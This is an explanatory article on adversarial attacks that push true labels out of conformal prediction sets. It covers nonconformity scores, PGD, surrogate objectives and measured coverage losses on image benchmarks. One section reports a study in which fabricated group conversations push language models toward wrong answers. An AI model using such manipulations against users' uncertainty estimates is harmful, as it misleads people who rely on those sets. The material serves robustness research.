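# Test-time adversarial attacks on conformal prediction sets

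## Conformal prediction sets and the attacker who perturbs test inputs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of a model's predictions. A conformal image classifier returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set contains the correct label with a probability that the user chooses in advance, often 90%. This guarantee holds however accurate the model is, but it assumes that new inputs resemble the examples on which the user tuned the method. A test-time adversarial attack deliberately violates that assumption. After training and tuning, an attacker slightly alters an input so that the set omits the correct label or grows too large to be useful.

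### Split conformal prediction

The version in widest use is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues first described in 2002, according to the history that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give. It rests on a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number for how badly the label y fits the input x according to the model. Higher means a worse fit. The recipe, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay it out, has four steps:

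1. Take a trained model and freeze it.
2. Choose a nonconformity score that uses the model's output.
3. Gather n labelled examples that the model never saw in training (the calibration set) and compute the score of each example's true label. Sort the scores. The ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest is the threshold q, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label with s(x, y) ≤ q.

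The calibration set must have a minimum size. With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine calibration examples, the required position lies past the end of the sorted list of scores, so the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every label.

The simplest score for a classifier is one minus the probability p(y|x) that the model assigns to the label:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y|x)

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) calls this the HPS score, after the "homogeneous" prediction sets it tends to produce. Other papers call it THR, TPS or LAC.

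Suppose the calibration set holds 19 examples and α = 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Say that score is 0.58. A label enters the set if 1 − p(y|x) ≤ 0.58, so the model must give it a probability of at least 0.42. The problem has four classes, and on a clean (unperturbed) input the model gives the true label a probability of 0.55 and the other labels 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the true label reaches 0.42, so it is the only label in the prediction set. The true label's score is 0.45, which is 0.13 below the threshold.

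Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that if the probabilities are the true ones, a single cut-off like this one gives the smallest average set of any rule with the same coverage. Each label added to a set increases its size by one and its coverage by the label's probability, so the way to reach 90% coverage with the smallest average set is to take the most probable labels first, across all inputs at once. The cut-off can also produce empty sets, which in the example happens for any input whose top probability is below 0.42.

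The objection to HPS is that it applies the same cut-off to easy inputs, where one label has nearly all the probability, and to hard ones, where the probability is spread thin. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, argued that this leaves hard inputs with too little coverage, and they proposed a score that takes in the whole ranking of labels. It is now known as the APS score, for adaptive prediction sets:

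s(x, y) = (sum of p(y′|x) over all labels y′ with p(y′|x) > p(y|x)) + u · p(y|x)

The APS score of a label y is the total probability of every label ranked above y, plus a random share u of y's own probability, with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. APS needs separate calibration, which gives it its own threshold. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the APS scores of true labels would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Romano and colleagues point out, and the threshold would be near 1 − α. The table compares the two scores for the four-class input, with an APS threshold of 0.90 and u = 0.5 chosen for illustration.

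| Label | Probability | HPS score | In set at q = 0.58 | APS score (u = 0.5) | In set at q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes | 0.275 | yes |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.75 | no | 0.675 | yes |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.85 | no | 0.875 | yes |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.95 | no | 0.975 | no |

HPS returns one label here. APS includes the third label only when the random share u is at most 2/3, so it returns three labels two times out of three and two labels otherwise. If the model's probabilities are right, APS covers the true label for this input with probability 0.55 + 0.25 + (2/3 × 0.15) = 0.90, which is the coverage the user wanted. HPS covers it with probability only 0.55 and makes up the difference with higher coverage on easier inputs.

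Papers differ in the sign convention they use for scores. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) uses conformity scores, where higher means a better fit, and keeps the labels whose scores are at or above a low quantile. The idea is the same as with scores where lower means a better fit, but the inequality is reversed.

### The guarantee and what it assumes

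Coverage is the share of test inputs whose set contains the true label. For split conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and Bates give these bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

The upper bound also requires that no two scores tie. Neither bound depends on the model's accuracy, so coverage holds even for a bad model, although its prediction sets will be large.

The bounds require the data points to be exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. An attack breaks the proof of the bounds at one identifiable step. The proof sorts the 19 calibration scores together with the score of the test input's true label. If all 20 data points are exchangeable, the test score is equally likely to be in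 any of the 20 positions. The set contains the true label exactly when the test score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, which happens in 18 of the 20 positions, so the coverage probability is 90%.

This argument does not hold for a perturbed test input. The calibration scores come from unperturbed inputs, but the attacker chooses a change to the test input that raises the true label's score, so that score is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores. Gendler and colleagues explain that the predictor still compares this inflated score with a threshold meant for clean ones.

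Even without an attacker, the coverage guarantee holds only on average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B have 90% coverage. This matters when interpreting attack results, because the guarantee doesn't protect any particular input, and the set for the input an attacker targets may already have been wrong before the attack.

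The other limit is that the 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. For any one calibration set, the long-run coverage follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. With 19 examples, this is Beta(18, 2), with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. A measured coverage of 88% under attack may therefore be due to the random choice of calibration set.

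### The attacker's budget and knowledge

An attacker free to change an input without limit could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and the "true label" would change with it. Attack papers therefore fix a perturbation budget. The attacker replaces x with x + δ, where the size of δ is at most ε. For images, two ways of measuring size are common:

- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values. It limits the total change.
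- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. It lets every pixel move, each by at most ε.

The same ε allows very different perturbations under these norms, so results under one do not carry over to the other at the same ε. A small colour image from the CIFAR-10 benchmark has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.125 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.002, less than one step of the usual 256 brightness levels, though the attacker may also concentrate it on a few pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values move by eight steps at once, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. For binary data such as graphs, where pixel norms make little sense, Zargarbashi and colleagues count flipped bits instead, with separate limits for additions and deletions.

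Test-time attacks are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes test inputs. In poisoning attacks, the attacker instead corrupts data that the system learns from or calibrates on. The standard setting for test-time attacks uses clean calibration, meaning that the threshold is computed on unperturbed examples. Some experiments use attacked calibration, where the threshold is computed on examples that an attack has already altered.

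The attacker's knowledge is the other half of the threat model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning between white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, and black-box attackers, who have little or none and may only be able to submit queries and read the answers. Gray-box attackers sit in between. They may know the architecture but not the parameters, for instance. A conformal predictor has more parts to know about than a plain classifier does:

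- the model, including the parameters from which an attacker computes gradients
- the true label of the input, without which the attacker cannot be sure which label to push out
- the nonconformity score
- the threshold q, or else α and the calibration set, from which q follows

"White-box" can describe attackers with different knowledge. An attacker who has the model and the true label can lower that label's probability without knowing anything about conformal prediction. One who also knows the score and the threshold can tell exactly when the label has left the set, and can then stop or use the rest of the budget for something else. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker also includes knowledge of any defences. These are strong assumptions, and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. Researchers use white-box attackers mainly to assess the worst case.

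### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks on images use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a measure of error. PGD leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss:

1. Start from the clean input, or from a random point within the budget around it.
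2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move the input a small step in that direction. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value moves by the same amount.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each value's change to ε; for ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε.
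5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds or until the loss stops rising. The attacker can also restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

As a formula, for an ℓ∞ budget and with η for the step size:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + η · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

L is the loss on the true label y, and Π is the projection in step 4. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p(y|x). Raising it lowers the true label's probability and so raises that label's HPS score, so an attack built for ordinary classifiers works on conformal sets without modification. An attacker with another aim uses the same loop with a different L.

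PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that this method takes little compute but underestimates how vulnerable a model is. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attributes PGD's advantage to its repeated steps and random starts, and notes that the gap is widest on models trained to resist attack. Madry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual examples. The runs ended at similarly high losses, so they argued that PGD comes close to the worst that any attacker relying on gradients can do. This argument is plausible but empirical. A better attack may still remove a label from the prediction set when PGD fails to, so coverage measured under PGD is an upper bound on coverage under the worst perturbation in the budget.

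An attacker without access to gradients has to use queries to estimate which directions to perturb the input in. Madry and colleagues found their best models considerably more resistant to such attacks than to the strongest gradient-based ones.

### Lost coverage and larger sets

The attacker may try to push the true label out of the prediction set (a coverage attack) or to enlarge the set (a size attack).

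Lost coverage harms users without their noticing. A doctor who reads a prediction set as the list of possible diagnoses will stop considering any that are missing. If the attack leaves a single wrong label in the set, the output looks just like a confident correct answer, and the doctor has no cue to look further. A coverage attack creates misleadingly small sets deliberately, but they can also occur on clean data. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows an unaltered image from CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, on which the model put 0.998 of its probability on one label while the true label ranked 27th.

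A size attack can leave the true label in the prediction set, so the coverage guarantee still formally holds, as it would for a set of all possible labels. But the larger set is less informative to the user. Set size is supposed to indicate how hard an input is, and Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, cites evidence that people are more accurate at a task when they get smaller prediction sets. In the clean CIFAR-100 results of Akhavan Attar and colleagues, sets built with the APS score averaged 3.17 labels at 90% coverage and 25.79 at 99%. A person can check three candidates by hand, but with 26, most people would fall back on their own judgement or send the case to someone else. An attacker who can force sets that large at will can therefore stop people from using the predictor, even though its sets still contain the true label.

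## How a perturbation pushes the true label out of the set

An ordinary evasion attack looks for a small change to the input that makes the classifier predict something else. Against a conformal predictor with clean calibration the goal is different, as Zargarbashi and colleagues point out: the attacker wants the prediction set to exclude the true label. For an input x with true label y, that means finding a perturbation δ within the budget such that

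s(x + δ, y) > q

Since q stays fixed, everything depends on how far the attacker can raise the true label's nonconformity score. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, define the highest score within reach as

s̄(x, y) = sup s(x̃, y) over all x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε

where "sup" is the least upper bound, which for a continuous score is simply the maximum. If s̄(x, y) is at most q, no attack within the budget can remove the label. If it is above q, some perturbation can. The share of inputs with s̄(x, y) ≤ q is the coverage that remains under the worst possible attack. Nobody can usually compute s̄ exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so attackers approach it from below with gradient steps.

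### One input, step by step

In the earlier four-class example, with the HPS score and a threshold of 0.58, the true label starts with a probability of 0.55 and a score of 0.45. The attacker runs PGD to maximize this score. If the first step, projected back into the budget when necessary, lowers the true label's probability to 0.48, its score rises to 0.52. This is still under 0.58, so the attacker takes another step. The label leaves the set as soon as its probability falls below 0.42.

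Stopping right there may not suit the attacker. If the true label has 0.41 at that moment and its strongest rival 0.40, no label reaches 0.42 and the set is empty, which would make most users suspicious. With some budget left, the attacker can continue until the rival enters:

| Label | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Attacked HPS score | In set at q = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.70 | no |
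| Second | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.93 | no |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.97 | no |

The set has one label, just as it had on the clean image, but now it is the wrong one.

### What the attacker can maximise

The usual PGD loss, −log p(y|x), is called cross-entropy. Against HPS, a single-input attack has little to gain from anything more specialised. Writing p for the true label's probability, the gradients of the loss and of the score are

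∇(−log p) = −∇p / p

∇(1 − p) = −∇p

The gradients of the HPS score and the cross-entropy loss point in the same direction and differ only in length. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) uses the same chain rule to link attacks on a classifier's loss to the HPS score. A version of PGD that uses only the sign of the gradient, or rescales every step to a fixed length, follows the same path with either objective. The paths can differ if the attacker uses raw gradients. Classifiers normally produce probabilities with the softmax function, which makes ∇p proportional to p, so the gradient of the HPS score shrinks toward zero as p does, while the cross-entropy gradient does not. With a cut-off of 0.42, the true label leaves the set long before this matters, but it can matter for predictors that keep labels with probabilities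 far below 1%.

APS is harder to attack. While the true label is ranked first, its score is u · p, a random share of its own probability, so an attacker who follows the score's gradient raises that probability when they need to lower it. In the example with u = 0.5, raising p from 0.55 to 0.65 lifts the score only from 0.275 to 0.325, far below the threshold of 0.90. A change of rank raises the score much more. If the true label and its rival are tied at 0.45, the score jumps from 0.225 to 0.675 when the rival moves ahead, because the rival's whole probability now counts. The gradient on either side of the tie does not reflect this jump.

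An attacker can avoid the problem by using cross-entropy until a rival overtakes the true label, then switching to the APS score. Another option is to replace the hard ranking with a smooth approximation. *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) uses smooth sorting for the steps that depend on rank, so that gradients can pass through conformal prediction to train better models, and an attacker can use the same technique.

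Once the true label is no longer ranked first, the attacker should move probability onto the labels above it, because lowering p is not enough. The attacked probabilities in the table, 0.30 for the true label and 0.60 for its rival, give an APS score of 0.60 + 0.30u. This never exceeds 0.90, so the perturbation that defeated HPS fails against APS. A perturbation that gives the true label 0.20, the rival 0.50 and the other two labels 0.15 each makes the true label less probable but lowers its APS score to 0.50 + 0.20u. A better perturbation for the attacker leaves the true label at 0.30 and raises the rival to 0.68 by taking probability from the two least likely labels. The score is then 0.68 + 0.30u, and the true label leaves the set when u is above about 0.73, or 27% of the time. Cross-entropy depends only on the true label's probability, so it is the same for this perturbation as for the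 one in the table.

The random term also means that an attack on APS often succeeds only with some probability. If the predictor draws u afresh for each input, the attacker cannot know it in advance, but can simply use its average of 1/2 in the objective. To be certain of removing the label, the attacker must put at least 0.90 of the probability on labels ranked above it.

A third kind of objective targets the crossing itself. The outcome the attacker cares about is a step function, 0 while the label is in the set and 1 once it is out, and its gradient is zero on both sides of the step. Stutz and colleagues smooth this step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and a temperature T that controls its steepness. Their training loss includes a term that penalises the model when the true label is likely to be missing from the set. An attacker would maximise the same term, which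 for a nonconformity score is

σ( (s(x, y) − q) / T )

As T approaches zero, the curve approaches the true step. With q = 0.58 and T = 0.05, the surrogate multiplies the gradient of the score by about 5 when the score is 0.57, by 1.3 when it is 0.45 and by 0.001 when it is 0.10. This concentrates the attack on labels close to the threshold, with almost no effort spent on confident ones. The surrogate is also inexact near the threshold, where precision matters most, a weakness that *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025) identifies in smooth surrogates generally. Moving a score from 0.57 to 0.59 removes the label from the set but raises the surrogate only from 0.45 to 0.55.

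For one input with its own budget, this surrogate has no real advantage, because it rises whenever the score rises and so the same perturbation maximizes both. It becomes useful when many inputs share a budget and the attacker has to decide how to divide it among them.

### When a wrong prediction is still covered

With HPS, the relation between misclassification and lost coverage depends on the probability cut-off, 1 − q, and the number of classes K:

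- If the cut-off is above 1/2, only the top label can be in the set. Every misclassified input is then uncovered.
- If the cut-off is at most 1/K, the top label is always in the set, because the largest of K probabilities is at least 1/K. Every uncovered input is then misclassified.
- Between these values, either can happen without the other.

The running example, with a cut-off of 0.42 and four classes, lies in the middle range. An attack that gives the true label 0.45 and a rival 0.50 causes a misclassification, but the set still contains both labels. An attack that lowers the true label to 0.40 but leaves it on top removes it from the set without changing the predicted label. This effect is known from attacks on confidence estimates.

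Experiments with language models show that the share of answers an attack changes can be a poor guide to how much coverage is lost. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) had four open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions alone and calibrated HPS sets on those answers. They then showed each model the same questions with a fabricated conversation in which six other participants all gave the same wrong answer. This attack alters the text around the question and has no norm budget, but the threshold works as it does for images. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, switched from the correct answer to the wrong one on 49% of items. With a single threshold for all four models, which kept any answer with a probability of at least 0.0004, Llama's coverage under attack was 99.3%. Under the same attack, its coverage was 72% with a threshold calibrated on its answers alone,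 which required a probability of about 0.013. The reported coverage may therefore depend heavily on which other models' answers were in the calibration set.

### Counting the inputs that cross the threshold

Hu and Su also give an exact account of where lost coverage comes from. Compare each input's true-label score before and after the attack. Let A be the share of inputs that are covered both times, B the share that the attack pushes out of coverage, and C the share that it pulls in. Then

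coverage before = A + B

coverage after = A + C

coverage lost = B − C

This is part (i) of their Proposition 1. It follows from counting alone, so it holds for any score function and any attack, even one that doesn't raise every score. It also means that a rise in the average score doesn't matter unless scores cross q.

When the fabricated participants in the experiment unanimously gave a wrong answer, the attack pushed the true label out of the prediction set for 19.8% of all items and brought it in for 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points. When they all gave the correct answer, the true label left the set for 3.9% of items and entered it for 7.3%, so coverage rose by 3.4 points.

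An attack that directly maximises the true label's score need not bring any true labels into the set, because the attacker can keep the highest-scoring input found so far, including the clean one, so that no score falls below its starting value. True labels enter the set when the attacker optimises something else, such as cross-entropy against an APS predictor, or influences the scores only indirectly, as in Hu and Su's conversations.

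The identity shows why attacking uncovered inputs is wasted effort: raising their scores further cannot add to B. At 90% clean coverage, a tenth of the inputs are already uncovered, so the attacker can do harm only with the rest. On images, where every input has a separate budget, attacking uncovered inputs wastes only computing time. On a graph, where the attacker may change a limited number of edges and each change can affect many nodes, it uses up the budget. Maximizing cross-entropy encourages this waste. In the running example, cutting the true label's probability from 0.05 to 0.005 adds 2.3 to the loss without affecting coverage, while cutting it from 0.43 to 0.41 adds only 0.05 but removes the label from the set.

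*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in attacks on the accuracy of graph classifiers, where summed cross-entropy can draw the budget towards nodes that the model already gets wrong. Losses based on the margin between the true label and the highest-scoring wrong label tracked accuracy better. Applying tanh to the margin limits the gain from making a wrong prediction even more wrong. The sigmoid surrogate does the same for coverage because it levels off once a label is well past the threshold.

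Among covered inputs, the cheapest to expel are normally those just inside the threshold. For a small perturbation, the budget needed is roughly

ε ≈ (q − s(x, y)) / ‖∇s(x, y)‖

The gradient norm is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget. In the running example, the gap is 0.13. A label with a clean probability of 0.95 has a gap of 0.53, so at equal gradients, removing it takes about four times the budget. The estimate is accurate only for small perturbations. An input near the threshold can require a large perturbation if its gradient is small.

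Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into one predictor and sorted the questions by the probability it assigned to the correct answer before the attack. The threshold fell at about the tenth percentile.

| Percentile of clean probability | Clean coverage | Coverage under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 (below the cut-off) | 13.4% | 23.6% | +10.2 |
| 10–20 (just inside) | 87.3% | 47.4% | −39.9 |
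| 20–40 | 100.0% | 70.7% | −29.3 |
| 40–70 | 100.0% | 84.3% | −15.7 |
| 70–100 | 100.0% | 97.3% | −2.7 |

The group just inside the threshold lost the most coverage per question, but the 20–40 group is twice as large and accounts for more of the total loss, about 5.9 points against 4.0. Coverage rose below the threshold because the predictor was already confidently wrong there, with a median probability of 0.006 for the correct answer. The attack moved probability away from the predictor's wrong answer, and on 63% of these questions some of it went to the correct one. An attacker who picks the questions with the lowest probability for the correct answer would target this group and raise coverage.

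The number of inputs close to the threshold also determines how fast coverage falls as the budget grows. If an attack can raise scores by 0.05, and each 0.01 of score just below the threshold holds 1% of the inputs, it expels about 5% of them. Qian and Xing derive a bound with this structure. For clean calibration and small ℓ2 perturbations, the leading attack term in their bound on the coverage error is

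2 · ε · ‖∇p‖ · g

where g is the density of the true label's probability at the calibration cut-off. The result is first-order, so it describes how coverage begins to fall and says little about large budgets.

When many scores lie close to the threshold, a predictor can be fragile even without an attacker. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) describes graph classifiers so confident that their calibration scores cluster at zero. The threshold is then almost zero too, and harmless changes to the graphs pushed coverage as much as 53 points below its target. A highly confident model does not necessarily have a wide margin against attack, because its confidence on the calibration set also lowers the threshold.

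### What the attacker gains from knowing more

An attacker who has only the model and the true label can, in principle, attack HPS with ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss without losing effectiveness. Gendler and colleagues used this attack against undefended predictors on image benchmarks, and switched to a specialised variant of PGD for scores averaged over random noise.

Knowing the score matters more when the predictor uses APS, where lower probability for the true label does not always mean a higher score.

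An attacker who knows the threshold can also skip inputs that are already uncovered and use random restarts only where the true label is still in the set. If the inputs share a budget, the attacker can use the threshold to find those whose true labels are nearly out. Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection, because an attacker who has the model, knows α and the score, and can collect labelled examples from the same distribution can compute a very similar quantile. Some objectives don't use the threshold. For instance, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces it with the true label's score inside a sigmoid, though that attack targets set size.

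Attackers without gradients can search instead. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most damaging candidate perturbations, combines them and adds random changes. It needs only the value of the objective, so the attacker can minimise measured coverage without a smooth surrogate. This suits an attack on many nodes at once, where coverage falls slightly each time a node's true label leaves its set. For a single input, coverage is either 1 or 0 and doesn't change until the label is already out, so the score is a better objective.

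Knowledge also helps in choosing *which* inputs to attack. Hu and Su compared attackers who could each target 10% of the questions and chose them without the answer key:

- An attacker who saw the predictor's confidence on clean queries picked the least confident answers. Coverage on the chosen questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%.
- One who saw only the prediction sets picked the largest, and coverage there fell by 37.9 points.
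- One with no access to the predictor ranked the questions with a separate language model and still cost it 36.4 points.
- Random choice cost 14.3 points.

Hiding the model's probabilities would thus have helped the defender very little. However, the comparison covers only the choice of targets. The fabricated participants always backed an answer that the experimenters knew to be wrong, whereas a real attacker who didn't know the correct answer would sometimes promote it by mistake.

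### Regression intervals

When the model predicts a number, the conformal predictor returns an interval, and in a coverage attack the attacker tries to move that interval off the true value y. With the simplest score, the absolute error |y − f(x)|, the interval runs from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. The attacker only has to push the prediction f(x) more than q away from y, and the user still sees an interval of the usual width, 2q.

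Conformalized quantile regression allows the length to vary. It uses two models, one for a low quantile of the outcome, lo(x), and one for a high quantile, hi(x). Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, attack this version, in which the score and interval are

s(x, y) = max{ lo(x) − y, y − hi(x) }

C(x) = [ lo(x) − q, hi(x) + q ]

The score is negative when y lies between the two predicted quantiles. The attacker can raise it above q by pushing the lower quantile above y or pulling the upper quantile below y. The gradient comes from the larger term, which corresponds to the quantile nearer to y. That quantile may be harder to move, so a careful attacker tries both.

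Suppose lo(x) = 2, hi(x) = 6, q = 0.5 and the true value is 5. The interval is [1.5, 6.5] and the score is −1. If a perturbation shifts both quantile predictions down by 1.7, the interval becomes [−0.2, 4.8] and the score rises to 0.7, above the threshold q. The interval no longer contains the true value, but its length is still 5.

Jeary and colleagues tested prediction intervals with a 90% coverage target on three simulated tasks in which several agents move in two dimensions. The models predicted the total reward over five time steps from the starting positions. The researchers attacked the models using the fast gradient sign method with an ℓ∞ budget.

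| Task | Coverage at ε = 0.01 | Coverage at ε = 0.02 | Coverage at ε = 0.04 | Mean length, ε = 0.01 to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 87.1% | 83.4% | 74.5% | 0.480 to 0.490 |
| Spread | 86.4% | 83.4% | 76.8% | 0.595 to 0.612 |
| Push | 89.1% | 87.5% | 84.1% | 0.643 to 0.652 |

As the attack budget quadrupled, coverage fell by 5 to 13 percentage points but the intervals grew by less than 3%, so a user monitoring interval length would have seen almost no sign of the attack. An iterative attack such as PGD might well have lowered coverage further at the same budgets.

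## How far coverage falls on image benchmarks

Ordinary image classifiers lose far more coverage than these regression models did. Gendler and colleagues made the reference measurements on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The first measurements

The classifiers were ResNets, a common type of deep convolutional network, trained only on clean images. They had 110 layers for the two CIFAR benchmarks and 50 for ImageNet. The researchers randomly split the held-out images into two halves, of 5,000 images each for CIFAR and 25,000 each for ImageNet. They calibrated on the clean images in the first half, with a target coverage of 90%. Then they ran PGD on every image in the second half, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.125 for CIFAR and 0.25 for ImageNet, and counted how many prediction sets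 still contained the true label. They averaged the results over 50 random splits.

Predictors using the HPS score reached their 90% coverage target on clean test images, but under attack their coverage fell to 27.27% on CIFAR-10, 29.24% on CIFAR-100 and 38.02% on ImageNet. The attack therefore removed the true label from at least 70%, 68% and 58% of the sets that had contained it. Chance explains almost none of these drops, because with 5,000 calibration and 5,000 test images, clean coverage varies between splits with a standard deviation of only about 0.6 percentage points. The average set size was about the same with and without the attack, so monitoring set size alone would not have revealed it.

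Gendler and colleagues ran the same experiment with the APS score but show the results only in a plot. Coverage again fell far below 90% on all three benchmarks. The attack was ordinary PGD against the classifier, which suits HPS better than APS, so an attack designed for APS might have lowered coverage further.

On both CIFAR benchmarks, coverage differed only slightly between the three network architectures tested. One was DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. Another was VGG-19, an older 19-layer design, for which coverage fell to about 30% on CIFAR-10.

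### Lost coverage and lost accuracy

The same perturbations also cause misclassifications, and Gendler and colleagues report accuracy before and after the attack. The last two columns of the table show coverage minus accuracy, with clean coverage taken as 90%.

| Benchmark and model | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attacked coverage (HPS) | Clean gap, in points | Attacked gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
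| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 89.9% | 26.7% | 27.3% | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 71.0% | 12.2% | 29.2% | +19.0 | +17.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 19.6% | 38.0% | +14.3 | +18.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 93.1% | 55.0% | about 30% | −3.1 | about −25 |

Coverage and accuracy differ because of two groups of images. Let M be the share that the model misclassifies but the prediction set still covers, and N the share that the model classifies correctly but the set misses. Then

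coverage = accuracy + M − N

For the ResNets, coverage and accuracy fell by similar amounts: 63 points each on CIFAR-10, 61 and 59 on CIFAR-100, and 52 and 56 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 model is right only 71% of the time, so a predictor with 90% coverage has to include many labels that the model ranks second or lower. These extra labels add about as much to coverage under attack as they do on clean images, so they don't make the drop in coverage much smaller. But on at least 17% of the attacked images, the set still contains the right label even though the model's top prediction is wrong.

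VGG-19 breaks this pattern. Its accuracy fell by 38 points and its coverage by about 60. The model's accuracy on clean images is above the 90% coverage target, so HPS calibration sets a cut-off that rejects some correct predictions even without an attack. Under attack, the true label often still ranks first but has too little probability to enter the set. The gap between accuracy and coverage under attack implies that this happened on at least a quarter of the images. An HPS set that leaves out the top label is empty, so these images got empty sets, which a user would notice, unlike a wrong label.

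Accuracy under attack does not reliably predict coverage under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack ranged from 23% for DenseNet to 55% for VGG-19, and on CIFAR-100 from 4% to 23%, yet coverage hardly differed between the architectures. One likely reason is that a model that is very confident on clean images also gets a strict cut-off for including labels in the prediction set, so an attacker can push the true label out of the set without changing the model's top prediction.

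### Undefended baselines in later studies

Later papers mostly propose defences and include ordinary split conformal prediction as a baseline. In *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (2023), Ghosh, Shi and colleagues used the same benchmarks, ResNet architectures, budgets and type of attack as Gendler and colleagues. Their undefended predictor covered less than 80% of attacked images on every benchmark, though they give the exact values only in a plot. However, their networks had trained on images with added Gaussian noise, which makes a classifier less sensitive to small perturbations.

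Jeary and colleagues attacked much smaller networks, with two to four convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a 200-class benchmark. They ran PGD for 100 steps, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other two. Coverage with the HPS score fell only to between 87.8% and 89.0%. Even the smallest loss, one point on CIFAR-100, is unlikely to be chance, because the average over 50 splits has a 95% confidence interval of only ±0.2 points.

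Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, plot coverage on CIFAR-10 against perturbation size. An ordinary conformal predictor's coverage drops to nearly zero at very small radii with both HPS and APS scores.

An earlier paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues has no comparable figure for images. They ran PGD only against defended predictors, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.125. The paper's undefended coverages of 87.2% and 85.9% come from a different experiment, in which the attacker flipped one or two calibration labels and left the test images unchanged.

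The table lists results for undefended methods calibrated on clean data. The number before each arrow is the 90% target, which coverage on clean data matches on average when the data are exchangeable.

| Study | Benchmark | Model (clean accuracy) | Norm and budget | Attack | Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendler and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 (89.9%) | ℓ2, 0.125 | PGD | HPS | 90% → 27.3% |
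| Gendler and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 (71.0%) | ℓ2, 0.125 | PGD | HPS | 90% → 29.2% |
| Gendler and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50 (75.7%) | ℓ2, 0.25 | PGD | HPS | 90% → 38.0% |
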